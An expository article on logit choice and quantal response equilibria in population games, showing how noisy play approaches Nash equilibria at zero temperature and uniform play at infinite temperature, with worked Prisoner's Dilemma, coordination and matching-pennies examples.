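# Nash Equilibrium at Zero Temperature, Random Play at Infinite Temperature: The Noise Limits of Population Games

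## Games, Nash equilibrium and choice with a temperature

In a population game, many players each choose one of a few strategies, and each player's payoff depends on how the rest of the population chooses. In road traffic, for example, a driver's delay on a route depends on how many other drivers take it. Game theorists usually look for Nash equilibria, the states in which no player could do better by switching strategies. But real people make mistakes or act on reasons that the payoffs leave out, so many models in economics and statistical physics let players favour the better strategies without always picking the best one. A single parameter, the temperature, sets how often players err.

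The term "temperature" comes from physics, where a cold system settles into its lowest-energy state and a hot one moves among all its states. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025) point out in *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* that the word is a metaphor in game theory. A cold player chooses almost deterministically and a hot player almost at random. One would therefore expect a Nash equilibrium when there is no noise, and equal use of every strategy when noise is unlimited. Some researchers test population models by checking whether they reach a Nash equilibrium without noise. Whether a model does, and which equilibrium it reaches when a game has several, depends on the details of the game, the choice rule and the limit.

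### Games and their equilibria

A payoff matrix lists what a player earns for each combination of the player's own strategy and the opponent's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each cooperate or defect, and with one common choice of numbers the matrix is:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

A best reply is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given behaviour of the opponent. Defection is the best reply to cooperation, earning 5 instead of 3, and also to defection, earning 1 instead of 0. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, which means it beats every alternative whatever the opponent does. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, although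 both players would earn 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated.

Other games have several equilibria. In *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, Osawa (2026) uses a coordination game in which two players earn 2 each if both choose the first strategy, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matching profiles are pure Nash equilibria, meaning that each player uses one strategy for certain. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks the first strategy with probability 1/3. Against such an opponent, both strategies earn 2/3 on average (2 × 1/3 for the first and 1 × 2/3 for the second), so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

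To turn a two-player game into a population game, suppose that players meet at random and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Physicists and biologists call such a population well mixed. Its state is the list of strategy shares, where the share x_i is the fraction of players using strategy i. If a_ij is the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, then a player using strategy i expects

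F_i(x) = a_i1 x_1 + a_i2 x_2 + … + a_in x_n.

Payoffs are always linear in the shares when players meet at random, but they need not be in other games, and in traffic they usually are not. A state is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use is a best reply to the current shares. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game can then also be read as a state in which a third of the players always use the first strategy, two thirds always use the second, and nobody randomises. The average payoff weights each strategy's expected payoff by its share, x_1F_1(x) + … + x_nF_n(x).

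### The logit rule

The most common way to add noise is the logit rule. A player who expects payoffs u_1, …, u_n from the n strategies chooses strategy i with probability

P_i = exp(βu_i) / [exp(βu_1) + … + exp(βu_n)],

where β = 1/T is the inverse temperature. Economists often call β the precision and write it λ. Suppose that one of two strategies pays 1 more than the other. At β = 1 the player picks the better one 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time. If the gap is only 0.1, the figure at β = 5 falls to 62%. Expensive mistakes are thus rarer than cheap ones, which separates the logit rule from models in which players slip with a fixed probability whatever the cost.

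An older and simpler rule than logit makes choice probabilities proportional to the payoffs themselves. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain its problems in games. It makes no sense for negative payoffs, and its predictions change when the same constant is added to every payoff, even though this leaves all best replies and Nash equilibria unchanged. Under the logit rule, the exponential function turns such a constant into a common factor that cancels from the numerator and denominator.

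There are two standard derivations. The history of the first is somewhat tangled, and Train (2003), in *Logit*, sorts out who did what: Luce obtained the formula in 1959 from axioms about choice probabilities, Marley showed that a particular distribution of random payoffs leads to it, and McFadden proved in 1974 that the formula requires that distribution. In this account the player does maximise, but maximises a payoff that includes a random shock. Each strategy i offers u_i + ε_i, the shocks ε_i are independent, and each follows the extreme value (or Gumbel) distribution, whose cumulative form is exp(−exp(−βε)). Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, gets from these shocks to the formula in three steps:

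1. Strategy i wins if its total payoff exceeds the best total among all the other strategies. The maximum of independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is itself a Gumbel variable with the same scale, so the rivals of i collapse into a single rival with base payoff V = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βu_j), where the sum runs over every j other than i.
2. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks with the same scale follows the logistic distribution, so strategy i beats this single rival with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(u_i − V))).
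3. Since exp(βV) is just the sum of exp(βu_j) over the rivals, substituting for V yields the logit formula.

Each shock has variance π²/(6β²), so its standard deviation is about 1.28 T. Temperature therefore measures the typical size of the shocks, in the same units as the payoffs.

The second derivation contains no shocks. The player chooses a whole probability distribution y = (y_1, …, y_n) over strategies, and picks the one that maximises expected payoff plus T times entropy,

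Σ y_i u_i − T Σ y_i ln y_i.

Entropy, −Σ y_i ln y_i, is zero when one strategy has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln n, when the probabilities are equal. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivative with respect to each y_i equals a common constant at the solution. This gives u_i − T ln y_i = constant, so y_i is proportional to exp(u_i/T), which is the logit rule again. The entropy term acts like a penalty on the effort of concentrating on one strategy, and T sets the size of the penalty. The expected payoff a player loses through noise is also limited. Putting all the probability on the best strategy gives zero entropy, and the entropy term can add at most T ln n, so the optimal mixture falls short of the best payoff by at most T ln n, or about 0.69 T with two strategies.

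The agreement between the two derivations is one case of a more general result. In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) proved that any smooth model with random payoff shocks of full support produces the same choices as some model with a deterministic cost of control. The converse fails because, with four or more strategies, the cost −Σ ln y_i produces choices that no distribution of shocks can reproduce. They also showed that, among rules that make choice probabilities proportional to an increasing function of a strategy's own payoff, the logit rule is the only one that either kind of model can generate.

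The two accounts imply different views of a player's welfare, but choice data cannot distinguish between them. In *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005) allow for both small shocks from accidental influences and large shocks that represent a real taste for variety. If the shocks are tastes, a player who passes over the strategy with the higher listed payoff has made no mistake. The average payoff counts only payoffs in the original game, not the shocks or the entropy term. It is a fair measure of how players do if noise is error, but it leaves out part of their welfare if noise is taste.

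### The two limits of a single choice

Both limits follow from the ratio of two choice probabilities, P_i/P_j = exp(β(u_i − u_j)). As T goes to infinity, β goes to zero, the ratio tends to 1 for every pair, and each of the n strategies gets probability 1/n. As T goes to zero, β goes to infinity and the ratio grows without bound whenever u_i exceeds u_j, so all the probability goes to the best replies. If several strategies tie for best, their ratio is 1 at every temperature, so they share the probability equally in the limit, as Bierlaire shows in a note on the scale parameter.

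The zero-temperature limit of a single choice with fixed payoffs does not determine the limit of an equilibrium, because payoffs in a game change with the shares of players using each strategy. At the mixed equilibrium of Osawa's coordination game, the two strategies have equal payoffs and the shares are 1/3 and 2/3. If the payoffs were fixed at those equal values, a player at zero temperature would choose each strategy with probability 1/2. But if the payoff gap in the game shrinks in proportion to T as the temperature falls, β times the gap stays finite, and the choice probabilities can converge to 1/3 and 2/3 or to any other split.

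When payoffs are fixed, lowering the temperature (raising β) reduces noise and increases a player's expected payoff. The derivative of the expected payoff with respect to β equals the variance of the payoff under the player's own choice probabilities, which is positive unless all strategies have the same payoff. *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) includes this result, stated as expected utility strictly increasing in β.

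Temperature also has no meaning apart from the size of the payoffs, since only the product βu, or payoff divided by T, enters the formula. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the temperature. Choice data alone can therefore identify only this product, not β and u separately. For this reason, Compte (2025) warns in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* that a particular value of β can be hard to interpret. A value of 3 means nearly perfect choice if payoffs differ by 5, and nearly random choice if they differ by 0.01. Comparing β across games is risky unless the payoffs are in comparable units. Multiplying all payoffs by a fixed positive number changes how fast behaviour approaches the zero-temperature and infinite-temperature limits, but does not change the limits.

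### An equilibrium at each temperature, or a process in the long run

In a game, the payoffs u_i depend on what the other players do, and their choices are noisy too. Theorists have modeled this mutual dependence in two ways, and each gives a different mathematical object whose limit can be taken.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a profile in which everyone chooses noisily by payoff and correctly expects how others will choose. For a single population with the logit rule, the shares must satisfy x_i = exp(βF_i(x)) / Σ exp(βF_j(x)) for every strategy i. At least one solution exists at every temperature, and at any temperature above zero each strategy keeps a positive share. As Osawa notes, drawing on earlier work by Hofbauer and Sandholm, the logit QRE of a game are the ordinary Nash equilibria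 of an altered game in which the payoff to strategy i is F_i(x) − T ln x_i. The extra term favors rare strategies and grows without limit as a strategy's share goes to zero. Taking the temperature limit here means following the solutions of the logit equation as β changes, and McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit QRE approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes.

The other construction is a process in time. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) studies a version with a finite number of players, each holding a current strategy. At every step, one player, chosen uniformly at random, draws a new strategy by the logit rule in response to the others' current strategies. The other players keep theirs. Because every strategy has positive probability at any finite β, the process can get from any profile to any other. It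 therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the profiles that persists once reached, and it converges to this distribution from every starting point. Auletta and colleagues propose the distribution as a solution concept in its own right and compute the players' expected total payoff from it.

A QRE and the long-run distribution of the revision process can differ greatly, as in Osawa's coordination game with two players and β = 5. A QRE in which both players use the first strategy with the same probability x must satisfy x = 1/(1 + exp(−5(3x − 1))), which has three solutions, at roughly 0.0075, 0.265 and 0.99995. The revision process has a single long-run distribution, in which the probabilities of the four profiles are proportional to exp(2β), exp(β), 1 and 1. In the long run, both players use the first strategy about 99.3% of the time, both use the second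 about 0.7% of the time, and they mismatch less than 0.01% of the time. At this temperature, a population can be settled on the worse convention in a QRE, but the revision process visits that convention only occasionally.

The term "logit equilibrium" has two meanings. Osawa and many economists use it for the fixed point, while *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) uses it for the stationary distribution of the revision process. A claim that "the logit equilibrium" approaches a certain state at zero temperature may be true for only one of these meanings.

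### The Prisoner's Dilemma from hot to cold

The Prisoner's Dilemma makes a good first example because it has a single QRE at every temperature, so no question of selection arises. Let p be the share of cooperators in a large, well-mixed population with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. A cooperator expects 3p, because meeting a defector yields nothing. A defector expects 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defection is therefore ahead by 1 + p, and the logit rule requires

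p = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 + p))).

The left side rises with p and the right side falls or stays level, so they are equal at exactly one value of p. The average payoff is p × 3p + (1 − p)(1 + 4p), which simplifies to 1 + 3p − p².

| β | T | Share cooperating | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.227 | 0.68 | 1.91 | 1.63 |
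| 3 | 1/3 | 0.042 | 0.13 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| infinite | 0 | 0 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As expected, play is uniform at infinite temperature and reaches the Nash equilibrium, universal defection, at zero temperature. But the average payoff keeps falling as the temperature drops from infinity to zero, and it is more than twice as high under random play as at the equilibrium.

This is consistent with the rule that a colder player earns more in a fixed situation. If one player in a population at β = 1 cools to β = 3, that player cooperates only about 2.5% of the time and earns about 1.88, compared with 1.63 for everyone else. If the whole population cools to β = 3, everyone earns 1.12. Cooling makes players defect more often. A player who switches from cooperation to defection gains 1 + p, but whoever meets that player loses 4 − p on average, which is larger at every value of p, so the population as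 a whole earns less.

Goeree and colleagues trace the same kind of curve for a Prisoner's Dilemma from a laboratory experiment. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets 0. The share of cooperators is about 0.15 at β = 0.4 and close to zero at β = 4. The average payoff is 5.75 under uniform play and 4 at the Nash equilibrium, so noise again benefits the group.

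In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, noise lowers the average payoff. With payoffs of 8, 0, 9 and 7 in the same order, defection is still dominant and mutual cooperation is still better for both players than mutual defection, but uniform play earns an average of 6 and universal defection earns 7. The payoff for being exploited is now so low, and the payoff for mutual defection so high, that noise lowers the average at every temperature above zero. Whether the average payoff rises or falls as a population cools therefore depends on how one player's choice affects the others, and a high average payoff is not evidence that individual players are choosing well.

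## Infinite temperature: every strategy used equally

Payoffs in a finite game are bounded, so with enough noise the differences between them have little effect on a player's choice. Let D be the most that a player can gain or lose by switching strategy while the others keep theirs fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, D is 2, the gap between defecting and cooperating against a cooperator. Whatever the others do, the ratio of two logit probabilities lies between exp(−βD) and exp(βD), so each of the n probabilities lies between exp(−βD)/n and exp(βD)/n. Both bounds tend to 1/n as β goes to zero. At β = 0.1, a player in this game cooperates with a probability between 0.41 and 0.61.

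These bounds apply to every QRE and to each step of the revision process. At infinite temperature (β = 0), the process's long-run distribution gives every profile the same probability, so it agrees with the QRE.

When everyone plays uniformly and players meet at random, each pair of strategies meets with probability 1/n². The average payoff is then the mean of the cells of the payoff matrix, which is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If payoffs are not linear in the shares, there is no payoff matrix, and the limiting average payoff is the mean of the payoffs F_i at the uniform state.

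### The first effect of payoffs

For small β, exp(βu_i) is about 1 + βu_i. The logit probability is therefore about (1 + βu_i)/(n + nβū), where ū is the mean of the n payoffs, and to first order in β

x_i ≈ 1/n + (β/n)(u_i − ū).

In a game the payoffs depend on the shares, but the shares differ from 1/n only by order β. This difference changes the payoffs by order β, which in turn changes the shares by only order β². To first order in β, we can therefore calculate the shares using each u_i against uniform play, which is the mean of row i of the payoff matrix.

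In the Prisoner's Dilemma the row means are 1.5 for cooperation and 3 for defection, so the share of cooperators is about 0.5 − 0.375β. At β = 0.1 the formula gives 0.4625, and the exact share is 0.4635. At β = 1 it gives 0.125, well below the exact share of 0.227.

The same expression appears in models of evolution. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, show that when payoffs are fixed, each strategy's probability changes with β at a proportional rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the player's average payoff. This is the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, with β in place of time. Hilbe (2011), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, discusses a model by Ohtsuki in which players imitate successful members of their population and occasionally switch strategy at random. When payoffs have little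 influence on imitation, the long-run share of each strategy again differs from 1/n in proportion to its row mean minus the overall mean.

The average payoff has a first correction too. Write r_i for the mean of row i, which is what strategy i earns against uniform play, and c_i for the mean of column i, which is what uniform players earn against strategy i. Substituting the new shares into the average payoff gives

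average payoff ≈ mean of all cells + β[Var(r) + Cov(r, c)],

where the variance and covariance give each strategy equal weight. The variance is the gain from choosing better strategies, and the covariance is the effect of those choices on others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the variance is 0.5625 and the covariance is −1.3125, so the average payoff starts to fall from 2.25 at a rate of 0.75 per unit of β.

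This initial slope does not determine the final average payoff. With payoffs of 8, 0, 9 and 7, the average payoff starts at 6 and at first falls at a rate of 1 per unit of β. It reaches a minimum of about 5.96 near β = 0.07, then rises to 7 as the temperature goes to zero.

### Why there is only one equilibrium when β is small

A game can have several logit QRE, but it has only one when β is small enough. The proof shows that the logit response is then a contraction, meaning it brings any two states closer together. The distance between states x and y is d = Σ|x_j − y_j|, and R is the largest difference between two payoffs in the same row of the matrix.

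1. Moving from y to x raises some shares by a total of d/2 and lowers others by the same total. The expected payoff of each strategy therefore changes by at most Rd/2.
2. If payoffs change by small amounts w_i, the logit probability P_i changes by βP_i(w_i − w̄), where w̄ is the average of the w_i under P. The sum of the absolute changes is β times the mean absolute deviation of the w_i, which is at most βs if every w_i lies between −s and s. Adding up small steps extends this bound to large changes in payoffs. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordination among language models, proves an equivalent lemma.
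3. Together, these bounds put the logit responses to x and y at most (βR/2)d apart. If x and y are both QRE, each is its own logit response, so d ≤ (βR/2)d. When βR is below 2, this is possible only if d = 0, so x and y are the same state.

The argument also gives a way to compute the QRE, by applying the logit rule repeatedly from any starting shares. Each application multiplies the distance to the QRE by at most βR/2.

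Suppose players lose 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Then R = 1, and the proof guarantees a single QRE for β below 2. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, solves this example exactly. If m is the share of the first strategy minus the share of the second, the equilibrium condition is m = tanh(βm/2). The only solution is m = 0 up to β = 2, and two more appear once β exceeds 2. So no general guarantee of this form can have a constant larger than 2.

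In other games the guarantee is stricter than necessary. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 has R = 4, so the proof covers only β below 0.5, although a single population has only one QRE at every β. Wang obtains a better condition in many games by discarding the parts of the payoffs that cannot affect choice, such as a constant added to a whole column. With two strategies, the condition becomes β|a_11 − a_12 − a_21 + a_22| < 4, which covers the Prisoner's Dilemma for β below 4 and Osawa's coordination game for β below 4/3. In numerical solutions of the logit equation for Osawa's game, extra equilibria first appear at β of about 3.11.

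A game with one Nash equilibrium can still have several QRE at intermediate temperatures. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) reports this for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. It can happen when the two players are free to cooperate with different probabilities, which is impossible in a single population with one set of shares. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 0.9, 5 and 1, so defecting against a defector gains very little. At β = 7.5 there is a QRE in which both players cooperate about 10% of the time, and two more in which one cooperates about 30% of the time and the other about 0.6%. At β = 50 only one QRE remains.

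### Uses of the limit, and the problem of duplicate strategies

Every logit model, including spin-chain models whose players choose by the logit rule, must give equal shares and the mean of the cells at infinite temperature. These values are a useful check on a formula or program. The first correction is a stricter check, because a program with the wrong sign on its payoffs would still give equal shares at β = 0, but the worse strategies would gain share as β rose.

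The limit contains no information about incentives because the choice probabilities no longer depend on the payoffs. Swapping the 3 and the 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma produces a coordination game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, but the shares at infinite temperature are still 1/2 and the average payoff is still 2.25.

But the limit depends on how the modeller lists the strategies. If "defect" appears twice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, under two names but with identical payoffs, uniform play means cooperating 1/3 of the time and defecting 2/3 of the time, even though the game is essentially the same. A player's payoffs in the nine cells add up to 17, so the average payoff falls from 2.25 to about 1.89.

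At any temperature, listing a strategy k times multiplies its combined odds by k, which has the same effect as adding T ln k to its payoff. This added amount goes to zero as the temperature does. With two copies of defection, cooperation's share at β = 1 is 0.138, compared with 0.227 in the original game. Both shares go to zero as β grows.

In games with several equilibria, however, a duplicate strategy can have a lasting effect. Hilbe uses a game that Goeree and Holt had studied in the laboratory. Two players receive 180 cents each if both choose "high", 90 each if both choose "low", and nothing if one chooses high and the other low. The column player also has a safe option that pays 40. If the column player takes it, the row player gets 160 for low and nothing for high. The continuous path of logit QRE that starts at uniform play ends with both players choosing high, but if the safe option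 appears twice, the path ends with both choosing low.

The first correction shows how a duplicate can change the direction of play. Hilbe also considers a version in which the row player gets 60 instead of 160. Against uniform play, low earns the row player 50 and high 60, so the share of high rises first. With two copies of the safe option, the column player takes it half the time instead of a third. Low now earns 52.5 and high 45, so the share of low rises first.

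No smooth alternative to the logit rule can fully avoid this problem. Hilbe considers rules that assign a score to each of a player's strategies, and proves that no rule can meet three conditions at once:

- the scores vary differentiably with the payoffs;
- adding copies of an opponent's strategy leaves the scores unchanged;
- a strictly dominated strategy never gets the top score.

To see why, suppose the opponent has three identical strategies, and one of the player's payoffs rises slightly against either one or two of them. Both changes leave the opponent with the same two kinds of strategy, so a rule that ignores copies must give the same scores in both cases. But for small changes, the effect of raising two payoffs is the sum of the separate effects, so raising the second must have no effect. The same reasoning applies to every payoff, so the scores cannot depend on the player's payoffs,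 and the rule cannot identify a dominated strategy. Nash equilibrium ignores copies but does not vary smoothly with payoffs.

### Where the uniformity comes from

When logit choice is modeled with random payoff shocks, the shocks dominate at infinite temperature, so a player picks the strategy with the largest shock. The limit is uniform if each strategy is equally likely to have the largest shock, which is an assumption about the shocks and does not follow from noise alone.

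Shocks are exchangeable if reassigning them among the strategies leaves their joint distribution unchanged (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok 2007, *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some correlated shocks. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that when shocks are exchangeable, strategies with equal payoffs have equal probabilities. The infinite-noise limit is therefore uniform for a family of models, including probit models with independent normal shocks of equal variance.

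Without exchangeability, the strategies can have unequal shares in the limit. Suppose three strategies have independent normal shocks with mean zero, and the first has a far larger variance than the other two. Its shock is the largest whenever it is clearly positive, so in the limit the first strategy gets a share close to 1/2 and the others about 1/4 each. Even with two strategies, any split is possible. Suppose the second strategy's shock is always zero, and the first strategy's shock is 1 with probability q and −q/(1 − q) otherwise. Both shocks average zero, but at infinite temperature the first strategy has share q. Haile and colleagues use constructions of this kind to prove that a QRE can match any behaviour in which every strategy has positive probability, unless the shocks are assumed to be both independent and identically distributed.

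Correlated shocks can also correct for duplicate strategies. If two strategies are really the same, their shocks should be too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a second copy of "defect", identical shocks for the two copies restore the total share of defection to 1/2 at infinite temperature. The nested logit rule, which *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* applies to games, covers the cases between independent and identical shocks. The modeller groups similar strategies and correlates the shocks within each group. At infinite temperature, a group of k strategies has a total share proportional to k^μ, where μ is 1 for independent shocks and approaches 0 as the shocks within the group become identical. With μ = 1/2, the two copies of defection together get 59%. However, the modeller must decide in advance which strategies are similar.

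In the account without shocks, only the entropy term counts at infinite temperature, and ordinary entropy favours equal shares. One can instead measure entropy against a reference distribution q, which might represent habit or the options that players notice first. The player then maximises Σ y_i u_i − T Σ y_i ln(y_i/q_i), and the solution is

y_i = q_i exp(βu_i) / Σ q_j exp(βu_j).

At infinite temperature the shares equal the reference q, and the average payoff becomes Σ q_i q_j a_ij, a weighted mean of the cells. The first correction becomes βq_i(u_i − ū), where the payoffs u_i and their mean ū are both calculated at the shares q. A reference of 1/2 for cooperation and 1/4 for each copy of defection restores the average payoff of 2.25. For a single choice with fixed payoffs, the reference matters at zero temperature only if several strategies tie for best, and these then split the probability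 in proportion to q.

### Games in which the two limits coincide

In symmetric matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both play heads and tails with equal probability, each strategy earns zero on average, so the logit rule gives each strategy probability 1/2 for any β. Uniform play is therefore a QRE at every temperature, and it is also the only Nash equilibrium.

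*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves that each zero-sum game in a class that includes matching pennies has exactly one logit QRE at every positive temperature, so a test on matching pennies could not find any others. Comparing the zero-noise and infinite-noise limits in this game can't show whether a program is correct, because a program that ignored the payoffs and always returned 1/2 would pass at both limits.

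Such games are easy to recognise. Uniform play uses every strategy, so it is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's strategies all earn the same against it. The first correction is zero under exactly the same condition. Bland and Turocy note that if uniform play is a QRE at one positive value of β, it is a QRE at every positive β and also a Nash equilibrium. Wang's coordination game meets the condition too, but a test can still look for its two additional equilibria above β = 2.

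Goeree and colleagues study a more informative version of matching pennies, in which the row player chooses up or down and the column player chooses left or right. The row player wins 9 instead of 1 when the outcome is up and left, and the other payoffs stay the same. The column player now chooses left with probability 1/6 at the Nash equilibrium, compared with 1/2 at infinite temperature. The row player chooses up with probability 1/2 at both limits, but more often at every temperature between them because of the higher prize. At β = 1, the logit QRE has up at about 76% and left at about 26%.

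## Zero temperature: which Nash equilibria noisy play approaches

As the temperature falls, smaller and smaller payoff differences affect players' choices. McKelvey and Palfrey proved in 1995 that logit QRE can converge only to Nash equilibria as the temperature approaches zero. The limit is most interesting in games with several equilibria, because logit QRE approach only some of them.

### Every limit is a Nash equilibrium

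Take inverse temperatures β_1, β_2, … that grow without bound, choose a logit QRE x^k at each β_k, and suppose that these states converge to a state x*. Then x* is a Nash equilibrium. For a single population the proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that strategy i is not a best reply at x*. Some strategy j then earns more than i there, by an amount 2δ. Payoffs vary continuously with the shares, so from some k onwards j is ahead by at least δ at x^k too.
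2. At a logit QRE, the share of i divided by the share of j equals exp(−β_k × the payoff gap), which is at most exp(−β_kδ). Since j's share cannot exceed 1, the share of i is also at most exp(−β_kδ), and this goes to zero.
3. Strategy i therefore has share zero at x*. Every strategy that remains in use is a best reply, so x* is a Nash equilibrium.

In games with separate player roles, the same argument works for each player in turn.

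A sequence of QRE may not converge, because it could alternate between two equilibria. But shares lie between 0 and 1, so every sequence has a convergent subsequence, and the distance from a QRE to the nearest Nash equilibrium must go to zero. The average payoff is a continuous function of the shares, so if the shares converge to an equilibrium, the average payoff converges to that equilibrium's average payoff. In Osawa's coordination game, the three QRE at β = 5 lie near the three Nash equilibria, which have average payoffs of 2, 1 and 2/3. The average payoff at zero temperature in this game therefore depends on which QRE one follows.

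The speed of convergence depends on the equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by switching alone, and near a strict equilibrium mistakes become exponentially rare as β grows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the share of cooperators at β = 5 is 0.0065, and the average payoff is 1.02. Near a mixed equilibrium the strategies earn almost the same payoff, and convergence is slower. For Osawa's game the logit condition is 3x − 1 = T ln(x/(1 − x)), and near x = 1/3 the right side is about −0.69T. The QRE is therefore about 0.23T below 1/3, and at β = 50 it is 0.3286.

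### What the proof requires

The number of strategies has to stay fixed while β grows. Suppose one strategy has payoff 1 and N others have payoff 0. The first strategy gets probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + N), which goes to 1 for any fixed N. But if a modeller adds strategies as the temperature falls, so that N = exp(β), the first strategy has probability 1/2 at every temperature.

Players must also have correct expectations. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, suppose each player wrongly expects the other to play uniformly. At zero temperature, the row player then always chooses up, and the column player, who is indifferent between left and right, chooses left half the time. At the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses up with probability 1/2 and the column player chooses left with probability 1/6.

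Finally, responses must sharpen without bound as the temperature falls. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, gives a rule that fails this condition, in which a player follows the logit rule with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks a strategy uniformly at random. The rule is as smooth as the logit rule and still gives better strategies more weight, so it meets the usual conditions for a well-behaved noisy response. However, in the Prisoner's Dilemma it keeps cooperation above 1/4 at every temperature, and the average payoff tends to 1.69 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1. Zhang proves that limits are Nash equilibria for any continuous rule under which the ratio of a worse strategy's probability to a better one's goes to zero as β grows. Choice models with random payoff shocks of a fixed shape all have this property, because raising β shrinks the shocks relative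 to the payoffs.

### Equilibria that no logit QRE approaches

The converse of the theorem is false, because some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit QRE. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither gains by switching alone, so (B,B) is a Nash equilibrium. But against an opponent who chooses A with probability q, choosing A earns q on average and choosing B earns nothing. At any positive finite β, every strategy has positive probability, so q is above zero and each player chooses A more than half the time. Therefore no sequence of logit QRE can approach (B,B). They all approach (A,A) as β grows, and at β = 5 each player already chooses A about 99% of the time.

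This can only happen at an equilibrium with a tie, because every strict equilibrium is a limit of logit QREs. Take a region around a strict equilibrium small enough that each player's equilibrium strategy still earns at least some δ > 0 more than any other. With n strategies per player, the logit response to any profile in the region gives each equilibrium strategy a probability of at least 1 − (n − 1)exp(−βδ). For large β, the response therefore also lies in the region, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point there, which is a QRE. Since the region can be arbitrarily small, there are QREs that converge to the strict equilibrium as β grows.

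Where there are ties, some equilibria are limits and others are not. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, work out a complete case, the minority game with three players. Each player picks one of two options and earns more the fewer others pick the same one. The Nash equilibria are of two kinds:

- One player picks the first option, another picks the second, and the third chooses between them with any probability at all.
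- All three players randomise equally.

The first kind forms a continuum, which includes every pure profile with two players on one option and one on the other. Kets and Voorneveld prove that logit QRE approach only the pure equilibria, the equilibria in which the third player mixes half and half, and the equilibrium in which everyone does. For example, they don't approach an equilibrium in which the third player picks the first option 70% of the time.

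The reason is that the other two players' errors shrink faster than β grows. When the third player really mixes, the other two have strict best replies, so their errors shrink exponentially. The third player's payoff gap is proportional to the difference between those two errors. The gap therefore goes to zero even when multiplied by β, so the logit rule gives each option probability 1/2 in the limit.

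The pure equilibria survive because their ties are different. If two players are on the first option and one is on the second, each of the two would still share with one other player after switching, and so is indifferent. Their error rate falls slowly enough for β times the payoff gap between the options to grow without bound. If payoffs are scaled so that the payoff from being alone on an option is 1 higher than from sharing it with both others, each of the two still errs about 3.4% of the time at β = 100. At a strict equilibrium with a gap of even 0.1, the error rate would be below 0.005% at the same β.

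### Trembling hands

Reinhard Selten proposed another way to rule out equilibria such as (B,B). An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of profiles in which every strategy has positive probability and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to all of them. In the game above, B is never a best reply once the opponent chooses A with any positive probability, so (B,B) fails. Since a logit QRE also gives every strategy positive probability, one might expect its limits to be trembling-hand perfect. McKelvey and Palfrey's paper contains a counterexample, shown here with one choice of payoffs (the row player's payoff comes first):

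| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Down earns the same as up against left and right, and 5 more against centre. If the column player might tremble to centre, however rarely, down is strictly better than up. By the same reasoning, right is strictly better than left, so (down, right) is the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. But logit QRE approach the equilibrium in which the row player mixes equally between up and down, and the column player mixes equally between left and right. The row player chooses down 57% of the time and up 30% at β = 1, and down 52% and up 48% at β = 5.

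Down's advantage over up is five times the probability of centre. Choosing centre lowers the player's payoff, so its probability falls roughly like exp(−β). As in the minority game, the advantage shrinks faster than β grows, so their product goes to zero. Selten's definition depends only on the sign of the advantage, while the logit rule also depends on its size relative to the temperature.

### The principal branch

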